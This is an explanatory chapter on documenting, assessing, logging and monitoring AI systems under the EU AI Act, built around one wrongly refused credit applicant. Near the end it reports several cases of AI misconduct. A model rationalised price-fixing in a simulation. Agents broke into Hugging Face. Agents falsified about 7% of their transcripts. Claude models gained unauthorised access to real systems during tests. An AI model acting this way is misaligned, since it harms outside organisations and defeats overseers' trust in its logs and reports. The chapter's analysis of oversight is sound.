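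Another reply is that the law can make the organisation pay regardless of what the employee did. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced because a third party also made a mistake. If a defective insulin app recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse fails to catch it, the patient can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. But the court may reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault. The manufacturer could therefore still blame a driver who was hurt while relying too much on an assistance feature, but blaming the driver would not reduce what it owed a pedestrian hit by the same car.

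This protects the victim better than it protects the nurse, whose hospital can still discipline her. To judge whether disciplining her would be fair, someone would have to know how many patients she had that night, what the app displayed, and whether the hospital had heard of earlier wrong doses. The hospital holds most of those records and has an interest in the answer.

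## What must be recorded while data are collected and a model is built?

To find out how another woman's missed payments ended up in the loan applicant's file, an investigator needs records that the data seller made before the applicant applied. Some facts about a system can be recorded later, because anyone who still has the model can test it again. But if an engineer deletes rows because they look wrong, nobody will know later unless the engineer records the deletion.

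### Questions that only an early record can answer

Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that a bias in a model's results may come from how somebody prepared the data much earlier. For the credit model, later questions would include these:

| Later question | Record needed | Why it is hard to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank commission the system? | Minutes with the purpose and the options considered | People leave, or remember the project by how it turned out |
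| Where did the data come from? | Seller, delivery date, and method of matching records to people | The seller updates or deletes its files |
| Who labelled the data? | Names or roles, instructions, and disagreements | The final file has only one label per case |
| What did engineers remove? | The rule, the number of rows and the reason | Deleted rows leave no trace in the dataset |
| Which versions did they train? | An identifier for each model, dataset and group of settings | A new file replaces the old one under the same name |
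| Which alternatives did they reject? | Test results for each candidate and the reason for the choice | Teams delete models they don't use |

In a credit dataset, the label is usually whether a past borrower repaid, and somebody has to decide whether paying 90 days late counts as defaulting. Deletions can matter just as much. Suppose the vendor's engineers removed 8,000 past borrowers with gaps in their employment history, most of them women who had taken career breaks. The model might then score such women badly, and nothing in the remaining data would show why.

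Records of rejected models can be useful evidence in a discrimination case. Suppose the vendor also trained a version without postcodes, which predicted repayment correctly for 93.7% of applicants instead of 94%. A court may want to know whether the bank could have achieved its aim with less harm, and this comparison would help answer that. It could also hurt the vendor's case, so the vendor has a reason not to keep it.

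### Datasheets, model cards and AI bills of materials

Researchers have designed standard documents to answer some of these questions. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the credit data should state that the seller matched payment records to people by name and town. An engineer who read that would have had a reason to check the records of people with common surnames.

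*MetaGAI* (2026) describes two related documents, data cards and model cards. Data cards contain much of the same information as datasheets, including where data came from and how representative they are. Model cards describe a trained model's intended use, evaluation conditions, performance and limitations, mainly to help prospective users decide whether it is suitable. If the vendor reports in its model card that it tested the model only on people with at least two years of credit history, this warns the bank not to rely on the model for recent immigrants.

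A bill of materials lists a system's components, so that a company can find every system containing a particular one. Software companies already use such lists to find the products affected by a flaw in a shared piece of code. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models, datasets and licences in a format that a computer can search. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* that a model card mainly documents a model's behaviour and intended use, while an AIBOM organises information about its supply chain. If the data seller withdraws a faulty delivery, a vendor with 40 models can find the affected ones by searching their AIBOMs in seconds, instead of reading 40 model cards.

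These documents have no obvious place to record why the bank wanted a score or which models the vendor rejected. Both would fit better in the design history file, which Raji and colleagues borrowed from medical device development.

All of them can also go out of date. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that audits based on documents from a single moment can't keep pace with agents, which may start new copies of themselves or use new tools. One partial remedy they review is an AIBOM that tracks components over time, for example after retraining. This would show that something had changed, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change mattered.

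### What Articles 10 and 11 of the AI Act require

Some of this record-keeping will become compulsory for high-risk systems in the EU in December 2027, when the postponed duties start to apply to credit scoring. Article 10 requires a provider that trains a model to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data, and look for biases and gaps.

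The words "as far as possible" matter for the refused applicant because they mean that one pair of merged records would probably not put the vendor in breach of Article 10. No large dataset is perfect, so a regulator would want to know what the vendor did to find such errors. The vendor would struggle to show this without records made at the time.

The vendor may need to know people's ethnicity to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The provider has to record why using the data was strictly necessary. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

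Deletion protects the borrowers, but a later auditor then can't repeat the test on the same data. The vendor should therefore record the method, the number of people in each group and the results before and after the correction, because an auditor couldn't check the work from a note that reads only "bias corrected".

*Article 11* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before a high-risk system reaches the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, the labelling and cleaning methods, and dated and signed test reports. This comes closer than a model card to explaining why the provider built the system as it did, although Annex IV doesn't expressly require a list of rejected models. The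 documentation is for authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems, and Article 11 gives the applicant no right to read it.

Smaller companies may provide the same information in a simplified form. The 2024 Act already included this option for small and medium-sized enterprises, and the European Union extended it in 2026 to "small mid-caps". *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the trade association ACT, gives that category's limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies.

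A company that chooses the simplified route must use a form from the European Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. The Commission had apparently not published the form by early December 2026, so it's unclear how much work the form will save. The amendment simplifies how companies provide the elements of Annex IV but doesn't remove any of them. That limit is sensible because a vendor with 30 employees could score as many loan applicants as one with 3,000.

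### Tracing one refused loan

Documents like these help an investigator only if they refer to one another unambiguously. Suppose the bank and its suppliers kept good records, and the investigator starts from the refusal. The identifiers below are invented, and the letters and digits after "hash" are the start of a code calculated from the file.

| Record | Identifier | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
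| Loan decision | D-48213 | Score of 580, limit of 600, the applicant's input file, model 3.2 |
| Model version | 3.2, hash a91c… | Training run R-117 |
| Training run | R-117 | Dataset DS-9, code version, settings, results of the rejected run R-112 |
| Dataset version | DS-9, hash 4e07… | Source delivery P-06, list of removed rows and reasons |
| Source delivery | P-06 | Data seller, date, contract, rule for matching names and towns |

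The first row comes from the bank's log of the live system. The applicant's input file shows that the four missed payments came from the data seller, which identifies the mistake in her case. Tracing the row back through the model shows where the 15-point penalty for each missed payment came from.

Following that second trail, the investigator discovers that the vendor trained its model on data from the same seller, which had used the same matching rule. The training data may therefore also contain merged records, which could affect every score the model produces, not only the one in the complaint. Such errors would tend to make missed payments look less closely related to default than they are, so a model trained on correct data might have deducted more than 15 points.

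The trail doesn't show how much the merged records affected the model. To find out, the vendor would have to retrain the model without the doubtful records and compare the scores, which it could do only if it had kept the code and settings of run R-117.

If the seller admits that delivery P-06 was faulty, the vendor can also use the same identifiers to find every dataset that contains it, every model trained on those datasets and every bank that uses one of the models. The banks can then look for applicants they wrongly refused, including people who never complained.

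One unreliable link is enough to prevent all this. If the record of R-117 gives only the filename "loans_final", someone may have overwritten that file since. The release process that Azarang studied had this kind of gap.

Benbouzid and colleagues recommend a lifecycle model in which each step can have its own documentation, version and owner, because even a complete trail of files doesn't identify who is responsible for them. They also recommend a justified decision at each critical phase on whether to continue. For the credit model, somebody would have had to accept the seller's matching rule before training began, and the investigator could ask that person why.

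### What a hash can and can't prove

The codes in the table are content-addressed references. A cryptographic hash function calculates each code from the contents of a file, so the code changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same code.

Suppose the vendor calculates the hash of dataset DS-9 on the day of training and gives the hash to the bank. Two years later, an auditor calculates the hash of the file the vendor presents as DS-9. If the hashes match, the auditor has the original file. If they don't, something has changed, but the hashes don't show what changed, who changed it or why. The change might be as minor as an engineer reordering the columns.

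A company can protect a whole series of records by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_n = H(e_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

*H* is the hash function, *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, and the two vertical lines mean that one follows the other. If someone alters the third entry, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. But the vendor could still alter the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, so it must periodically give at least the latest hash to an outside party, such as the bank or a public timestamping service. This needn't reveal any secrets, since nobody can work back from the hash to the dataset.

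None of this shows that the original entry was true. The seller's file already contained four missed payments that weren't the applicant's when the vendor calculated its hash, so the hash will match despite the error. To check whether the payments are hers, an auditor has to compare the file with information from outside it, such as the lender's own statements or the applicant's date of birth.

Automatic records can make false entries less likely. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed AIBOM during training, including hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. Another system, AICert, uses special hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Such a tool would make it much harder for the vendor to claim that it had trained on DS-9 when it had used another file. The tool would not protect the vendor against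 errors within DS-9.

### How complete are the documents?

Most of the measurements come from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets, because its pages are public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the site's public model and dataset cards in September 2026, and also cites Kapitsaki's study of popular dataset cards. Erfan and colleagues used a tool to generate AIBOMs from the pages of models with more than 100 downloads. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded a small sample of model cards in more detail, and *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier count of what models disclosed.

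| Source | Sample | Share with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 3,030,698 models and 1,028,533 datasets | A card of any kind: 66.4% of models, 71.1% of datasets |
| Kapitsaki | 11,682 dataset cards | Description of source data: 3.47%; section on bias and limitations: 6.81% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Datasets: 39.35%; technical limitations: 16.74%; safety risks: 9.76% |
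| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 model cards | Architecture and evaluation metrics: over 90%; out-of-scope uses: about 60%; interpretability: about 20% |
| Earlier count in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 models | Training datasets: 14%; bias: 18%; licence: 32% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but developers document how a model works more often than where its data came from or where it fails. Having a card doesn't mean a model is well documented, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted any file in the right place, even if it had no meaningful content.

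Automated scores can also make a document look better than it is. The AIBOMs scored 54.31 out of 100 on average, and the lowest score was 46.6. But 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the document's format and serial number, which every AIBOM had. Nearly all of them also had the description field filled in, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Some of the worst results may come from errors in the tool. No AIBOM had an entry for intended use, although this is a standard part of a model card. It's more likely that the tool failed to transfer the information than that nearly 98,000 developers left it out. The figures on datasets and limitations are more believable because they vary with how carefully people documented other things. Among models with a linked research paper and a named dataset, 49.04% had an entry on technical limitations, compared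 with 7.16% of those with neither.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found relevant mentions of the AI Act in only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.033%). Most were short statements about who was responsible for compliance, and some owners passed that responsibility to users. The lack of a mention doesn't prove a breach, since the Act may not apply to many of these models and a company can keep its documentation elsewhere.

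Hugging Face also hosts many experiments that nobody else uses. In an earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, 86% of the hundred most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A credit vendor's technical file is normally confidential, so we can't tell from public counts whether it is much better than the average public card, or worse.

### Public summaries of training data

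Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use the Commission's template, even if their model is open-source. The template has three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the general types of data. The second covers sources such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

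Models that were already on the market when the duty began in August 2025 have until August 2027.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026. They found four and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, giving more weight to important questions, and calculated separate results for transparency and usefulness.

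The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33.3% and 24.5%. The document answered a question about whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Enforcement seems to have increased the number of public summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit's group, the AI Accountability Lab, reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December, and another 46 models apparently lacked a summary. Companies also released more models during the year, so the threat of fines can't explain the whole increase. The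 AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

Most of the new summaries are weak. The AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of them by December, and only six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

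A novelist may want to know whether a company trained its model on her website. Many summaries list Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers didn't say which version they had used. Common Crawl publishes a new version every so often, and with the version number she could check whether it contained her pages. The lab also found no provider that listed the specific websites it had crawled itself, although the template requires this. Some companies didn't name their crawlers, so she wouldn't know which ones to block.

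The grades don't measure whether the documents are true. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and in the January study one person scored each summary before another checked the result. A company can also score well because it has little to disclose. Bria AI states in its summary that it used only licensed data, so many of the template's questions about scraping didn't apply.

The Commission may not find a false summary. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, it doesn't plan to audit the content, although it can act on complaints. The novelist may have to discover the problem first, relying on a summary too vague to help her.

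### Why records decay

The simplest reason for bad records is that good ones take time to write and bring the writer little benefit. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data as optional or unnecessary, especially when they work on several projects at once. Software can record the settings of every training run with almost no effort, but an engineer has to write down why they chose those settings or removed 8,000 borrowers from the data, and this part of the record takes more work and is the easiest to skip.

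A team that writes its documentation shortly before release has to rely on memory. It already knows which model was chosen, so the reasons for the choice may sound better than they did at the time. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that developers write specifications before building and document their work as they go. Developers can still be selective when they do this; according to interviews cited in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), they chose which ethical issues to document.

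Researchers are also trying to use language models to write these documents. This could help where the facts exist but nobody has put them into the right form. But if nobody noted why the 8,000 borrowers disappeared, a language model might supply a plausible reason. That would be worse than leaving the entry blank, because the investigator would stop looking for the real one.

Data and models from other companies often arrive without their history. The seller may regard its matching method as a trade secret, or may have bought the records from someone else. The history can also go missing between versions of a model. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model on which the company had based it. They didn't deduct points, because they were unsure whether the law required those details for a model that might predate the duty.

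Language models are trained on too much data to document with the care that a datasheet assumes. One reviewer spending a second on each of two billion web pages would need 63 years without a break. Nobody can state who wrote every page or whether it is accurate, and many pages will have changed or disappeared by the time anyone checks them.

A developer can still keep the addresses, the dates of the crawl, a hash of each page and the code used to filter out pages. The novelist could then get a definite answer about her website even if she had since taken it offline. The developer would need to save these records when it collects the pages, because a later crawl would find only what is on the web at that time.

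## What is checked before release and recorded in use?

A vendor with good records of its data and training must still show, through what the AI Act calls a conformity assessment, that the finished credit model meets the Act's requirements before selling it to a bank. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in its guide to the procedure that the provider is responsible for the assessment even if another company designed the system.

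### Who assesses a high-risk system?

Article 43 of the Act lets many providers assess their own systems, while others need a notified body:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Any other high-risk biometric system | A notified body |
| System for another sensitive use in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring or education | The provider |
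| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, lift or toy | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for these standards. If neither is available, a provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by a notified body, so delays in the standards lead to more outside assessments.

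The European Union clarified in 2026 that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If machinery law lets a manufacturer assess its own machine when it follows the relevant standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The credit vendor assesses itself, in three steps set out in Annex VI:

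1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, complies with the Act.
2. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the model, and its plan for monitoring the model after release, match the documentation.

The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which AESIA describes as an indicator of conformity but not a test of it. The three steps mostly compare documents and procedures with one another. The vendor tests the model earlier, during development, and could complete all three steps without noticing that it had chosen a poor test.

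### The dispute over self-assessment

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, interpreted the first draft of the Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They asked for stronger safeguards on internal assessments and for verifiable criteria. The two requests are related because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a vendor that assesses itself largely decides whether 94% accuracy is appropriate for a credit model.

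An outside assessor wouldn't necessarily be stricter. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that scholars have criticised the role of private assessment bodies because these bodies have contracts with the providers they assess. Under the Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this doesn't take adequate account of risks specific to AI. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves assessment bodies, so they may be inclined to value formal assessment.

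The best argument for self-assessment is that few outside assessors have much experience with hiring or credit systems, and a shortage of them could delay good products along with bad ones. The vendor also knows its model better than an outsider would. It has to sign the declaration and keep the evidence. An authority can later demand that evidence and fine the vendor if the declaration was wrong.

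The Act also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other sensitive uses without a new law. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could judge capacity by counting assessors, but someone would have to re-examine a sample of self-assessments to judge their effectiveness. Otherwise the evidence would be mainly failures that came to light, and faulty assessments that nobody noticed would count as successes. Self-assessment seems defensible as a starting point if authorities carry out such checks, but much less so otherwise.

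### capAI

*capAI* is a procedure that helps a company carry out such an assessment. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) developed it, largely at Oxford, to translate ethical principles into criteria that an organisation could verify. It produces three documents for different readers.

The internal review protocol is the longest and is confidential. It takes the company through five stages of a system's life and asks whether it is prepared to prevent, respond to and correct failures. For the credit model, the questions could include these:

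| Stage | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Design | Who decided that a score was needed, and which values should it respect? |
| Development | Where did the repayment data come from, and what biases might they have? |
| Evaluation | Which tests must the model pass, and who can stop the release? |
| Operation | Who watches for changes in performance and handles complaints? |
| Retirement | When should the bank stop using the model, and what happens to the data? |

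Unlike the OECD and FDA lifecycles, this sequence includes retirement. A company has to think about retirement before release, when it can still design the system so that someone can later extract the records.

The summary datasheet contains the information a provider must enter in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The external scorecard is for customers and the public and covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance. A bank could read the scorecard before buying the model, but it would see only the vendor's conclusions. To see the evidence, it would need a contract that gave it access to the protocol.

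Floridi and colleagues call the result an "independent" assessment, which is true only if someone independent carries it out. They also based the procedure on a draft of the Act, so a company would have to check it against the final text and the 2026 amendments. Readers have downloaded the paper more than 24,000 times, but the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for *capAI*. Companies may have used the procedure without telling the OECD, but there is little public evidence on whether it uncovers problems that an ordinary review would miss.

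### What system cards add

AI laboratories publish system cards when they release important models. A system card reports tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, often in much more detail than a model card. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, included two benchmarks that measure how well a model finds unknown security flaws.

A bank that wants a language model to draft credit memos could use some of this information. According to Anthropic, earlier cards described mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it's already doing. For instance, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical but then found reasons to engage in it during a business simulation. A model that reasons this way might also explain away a document that contradicts its draft recommendation. The bank could test for this before its loan officers rely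 on the memos.

A system card doesn't show whether a model is suitable for lending. It has no error rates for the bank's applicants, and it can't cover instructions the bank hasn't written yet or how much time officers will have to check a memo. The laboratory chooses most of the tests, and without a shared pass mark the bank can't compare two companies' cards. The transparency index found that readers often can't repeat the tests.

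The tests can also have gaps. Before its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests therefore did not show how badly a model might behave in that situation.

### What a log entry must hold

Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as the bank's credit model, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor operation. For remote biometric identification, it lists the minimum the logs must contain, including when each use began and ended and who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so the vendor has to decide which events to log.

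A good test of the log is whether someone who wasn't involved can run the same decision again and get the same score. For the refused applicant, that person would need an entry like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | D-48213, 14 March, 10:42 | Nobody can match her complaint to a record |
| Values the model received | €30,000, four missed payments, six years in job | A rerun may use data that someone has since corrected |
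| Source of each value | Missed payments: data seller's reply at 10:41 | Nobody can tell who supplied the mistake |
| Software | Model 3.2 and its hash; version of the code that prepares the data | A rerun may use different software |
| Limit in force | 600 | Someone may apply today's limit to an old score |
| Output on the screen | 580, "missed payments" | Nobody knows what the officer relied on |
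| Human action | Officer 17 opened the case at 10:42, refused at 10:44, gave no comment | Nobody can tell whether a person reviewed the score |

The log has to contain the values themselves, not just a link to the applicant's file at the data seller. If the seller later removed the four missed payments from that file, a rerun using the link would produce 640 points, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had malfunctioned in March. A rerun with the original values produces 580, which shows that the model worked as designed on false data.

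The last two fields matter because a correct score doesn't prove that anyone considered it properly. They don't show what the officer was thinking, but if the officer spent two minutes and left no comment, that is a good reason to ask.

### Instructions and oversight

Article 13 requires the vendor to give the bank instructions covering the model's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, how to interpret its output, and how to collect and read the logs. Article 14 requires the model to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it.

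Under Article 26, the bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Either company can breach its duty while the other meets its own. For example, the vendor could provide a clear button for overruling the score, while the bank gives its officers two minutes per case and questions anyone who uses the button. The vendor's design would probably satisfy Article 14, but the bank's arrangements would probably breach Article 26. The breach is easier to prove if the vendor wrote in its instructions that a proper review takes ten minutes. If the vendor recommended only "appropriate human review", the bank can argue that two minutes is appropriate. Specific instructions therefore help the applicant, though some banks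 might prefer a competing vendor with vaguer ones.

### Why an assessment expires

A conformity assessment covers a particular version of a system for a particular purpose. It can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. The bank's applicants may change, which is called data drift. For example, a factory closure could bring in many more applicants with short employment histories. The relationship between the data and repayment can also change. If interest rates double, people with the same income and payment record may default more often than before.

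Other changes come from the companies. The vendor may retrain the model, or the supplier of the memo-writing language model may replace it with a newer version. The bank may change that language model's instructions from "summarise this applicant's record" to "recommend whether to lend". The underlying model would be the same, but it would now help to assess creditworthiness, which might make a low-risk tool a high-risk system. The bank might also start using credit scores to screen job applicants, though nobody had tested them for that purpose.

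Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the bank just continues to use the modified system. A change isn't substantial if the vendor planned for it in the initial assessment. The vendor could document in advance that it will retrain the model every January and release the new version only if it passes specified tests on fixed data. This is a sensible way to allow routine updates, but the tests need to detect harm as well as loss of accuracy. A plan that allows "periodic improvements" would leave nearly all decisions about updates to the vendor.

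### A drift check for the credit model

Banks often compare the distribution of new scores with the distribution at release. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of applicants in score band *i* at release, and *q*ᵢ is the share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By convention, a value below 0.10 suggests little change, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher suggests a large change. Suppose the bank gets these figures for its latest quarter:

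| Score | At release | Latest quarter | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 560 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 560 to 599 | 26% | 28% | 0.001 |
| 600 to 639 | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| 640 to 679 | 16% | 12% | 0.012 |
| 680 or more | 18% | 12% | 0.024 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |

The index is 0.08, so the check passes. But the share of applicants who score at least 600 has fallen from 54% to 42%. At 12,500 applications a quarter, that means 1,500 more refusals. The usual thresholds are only conventions, and the formula doesn't account for the bank's cutoff score. The bank should therefore also set a threshold for changes in its approval rate.

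Neither figure shows whether the new scores are wrong. Applicants may really have become riskier, or the data seller may have changed how it matches payment records to people. To find out whether the model still predicts repayment, the bank has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. Suppose 6% of borrowers with at least 600 points defaulted in the vendor's tests. Among 2,000 new borrowers, the bank would expect 120 defaults. It could set its alarm three standard deviations above that:

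$$120+3\sqrt{2000\times0.06\times0.94}\approx152$$

If 160 borrowers default, the check fails. The formula assumes that defaults are independent, which isn't quite true because a recession can affect many borrowers at once. The failure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

This check also leaves out people the bank wrongly refused, because they never got a loan to repay. The bank could learn more about them by randomly approving a few applicants just below the limit and tracking their repayments. It would lose money on some of these loans, but without them it could become steadily more unfair to applicants while its default figures looked excellent.

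### Who acts when the check fails?

The bank has the repayment data, so it will usually notice the problem first. Before an alarm occurs, it should give someone on its staff the authority to stop using the score while it investigates. If the bank has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Forty unexpected defaults might cost only the bank money, so they wouldn't necessarily trigger this duty. Evidence that the drift had mainly hurt one ethnic group would be a much stronger reason to report it.

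The vendor has to find out whether the model still meets the requirements, and if it doesn't, correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The vendor should also warn other banks that use the same version. If the repair is a substantial modification that the vendor hadn't planned for, the vendor has to assess the model again before the bank resumes using it.

Article 72 requires the vendor to look for such problems actively, under a post-market monitoring plan that explains how it will collect and analyse performance data throughout the model's life. The vendor can't see which borrowers repaid, so its contract should oblige the bank to send repayment data, preferably broken down by group. The bank's monitoring duty is less demanding than it looks, because a financial institution fulfils it by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

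The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the vendor has to write it before release. The European Union's amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start for credit scoring. A vendor that waits for the template may have trouble negotiating new data clauses with all its customers in time.

### When an incident must be reported

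Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deadlines range from two to fifteen days depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker, with ten days for a death. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. In practice, the duty will matter for credit scoring only once the other high-risk duties start.

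A model that systematically refused women because of their sex would probably have to be reported. It is less clear whether a single refusal caused by two merged records would have to be, although data protection law also protects a fundamental right. Applicants complain to the bank, so the vendor may not find out about either case unless the bank tells it.

After a serious incident, the vendor must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This matters because an engineer's natural reaction is to fix the fault immediately, and if the engineer replaces the model and overwrites the old settings, nobody else can confirm what went wrong.

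The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. An authority can also ask questions without waiting for a report. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

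### Records for agents

The credit model produces one score per application, but an agent might take fifty actions on the same file. Suppose the bank uses an agent to collect documents, query the data seller, draft a decision and prepare a letter. If the letter is wrong, an investigator needs to find out which step introduced the mistake and whether the agent had permission to take that step.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's objectives, permissions and limits before it starts, and then its actions, its use of tools, and every human decision. If the agent gives part of its task to another agent, the log should also contain the permissions it passed on:

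| Event | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Objective, permissions, configuration | May read credit files; may not send letters |
| Action | Tool used, request, result | Asked the data seller about her name and town; received four missed payments |
| Delegation | Task and permissions passed on | Second agent may contact her employer but not read her credit file |
| Escalation | Reason and recipient | Old address doesn't match; sent to officer 17 |
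| Approval | What the person saw and decided | Officer approved the second draft of the letter |
| End | Result and withdrawal of permissions | Letter sent; access to the credit file closed |

The approval record should identify the exact draft the officer saw. Otherwise, if the agent revised the letter after approval, the log would make it look as if a person had accepted the final text. The two agents' separate logs also need a shared case number, or nobody will be able to tell which agent's request led to the call to her employer.

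Cheng and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an agent that answers customers' emails, but haven't tested it in real use. Their records also depend on a log that the agent can't change. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The bank should therefore use a separate system to record the agent's actions and deny the agent permission to edit the log.

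A one-off assessment suits agents badly because their tools and permissions can change quickly. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including capAI, and found that they lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. They propose dividing a general claim into small tests that software can repeat. For the bank, one test could check every hour that each letter had an earlier approval with the same hash. A failure would immediately call into question the claim that people control the agent's decisions. However, software can confirm that an officer clicked "approve" much more easily than it can confirm that the officer read the letter. Lupo and colleagues' framework did well on a benchmark they designed, so others still need to test whether it finds real failures.

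### What records showed about Anthropic's test incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be isolated. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

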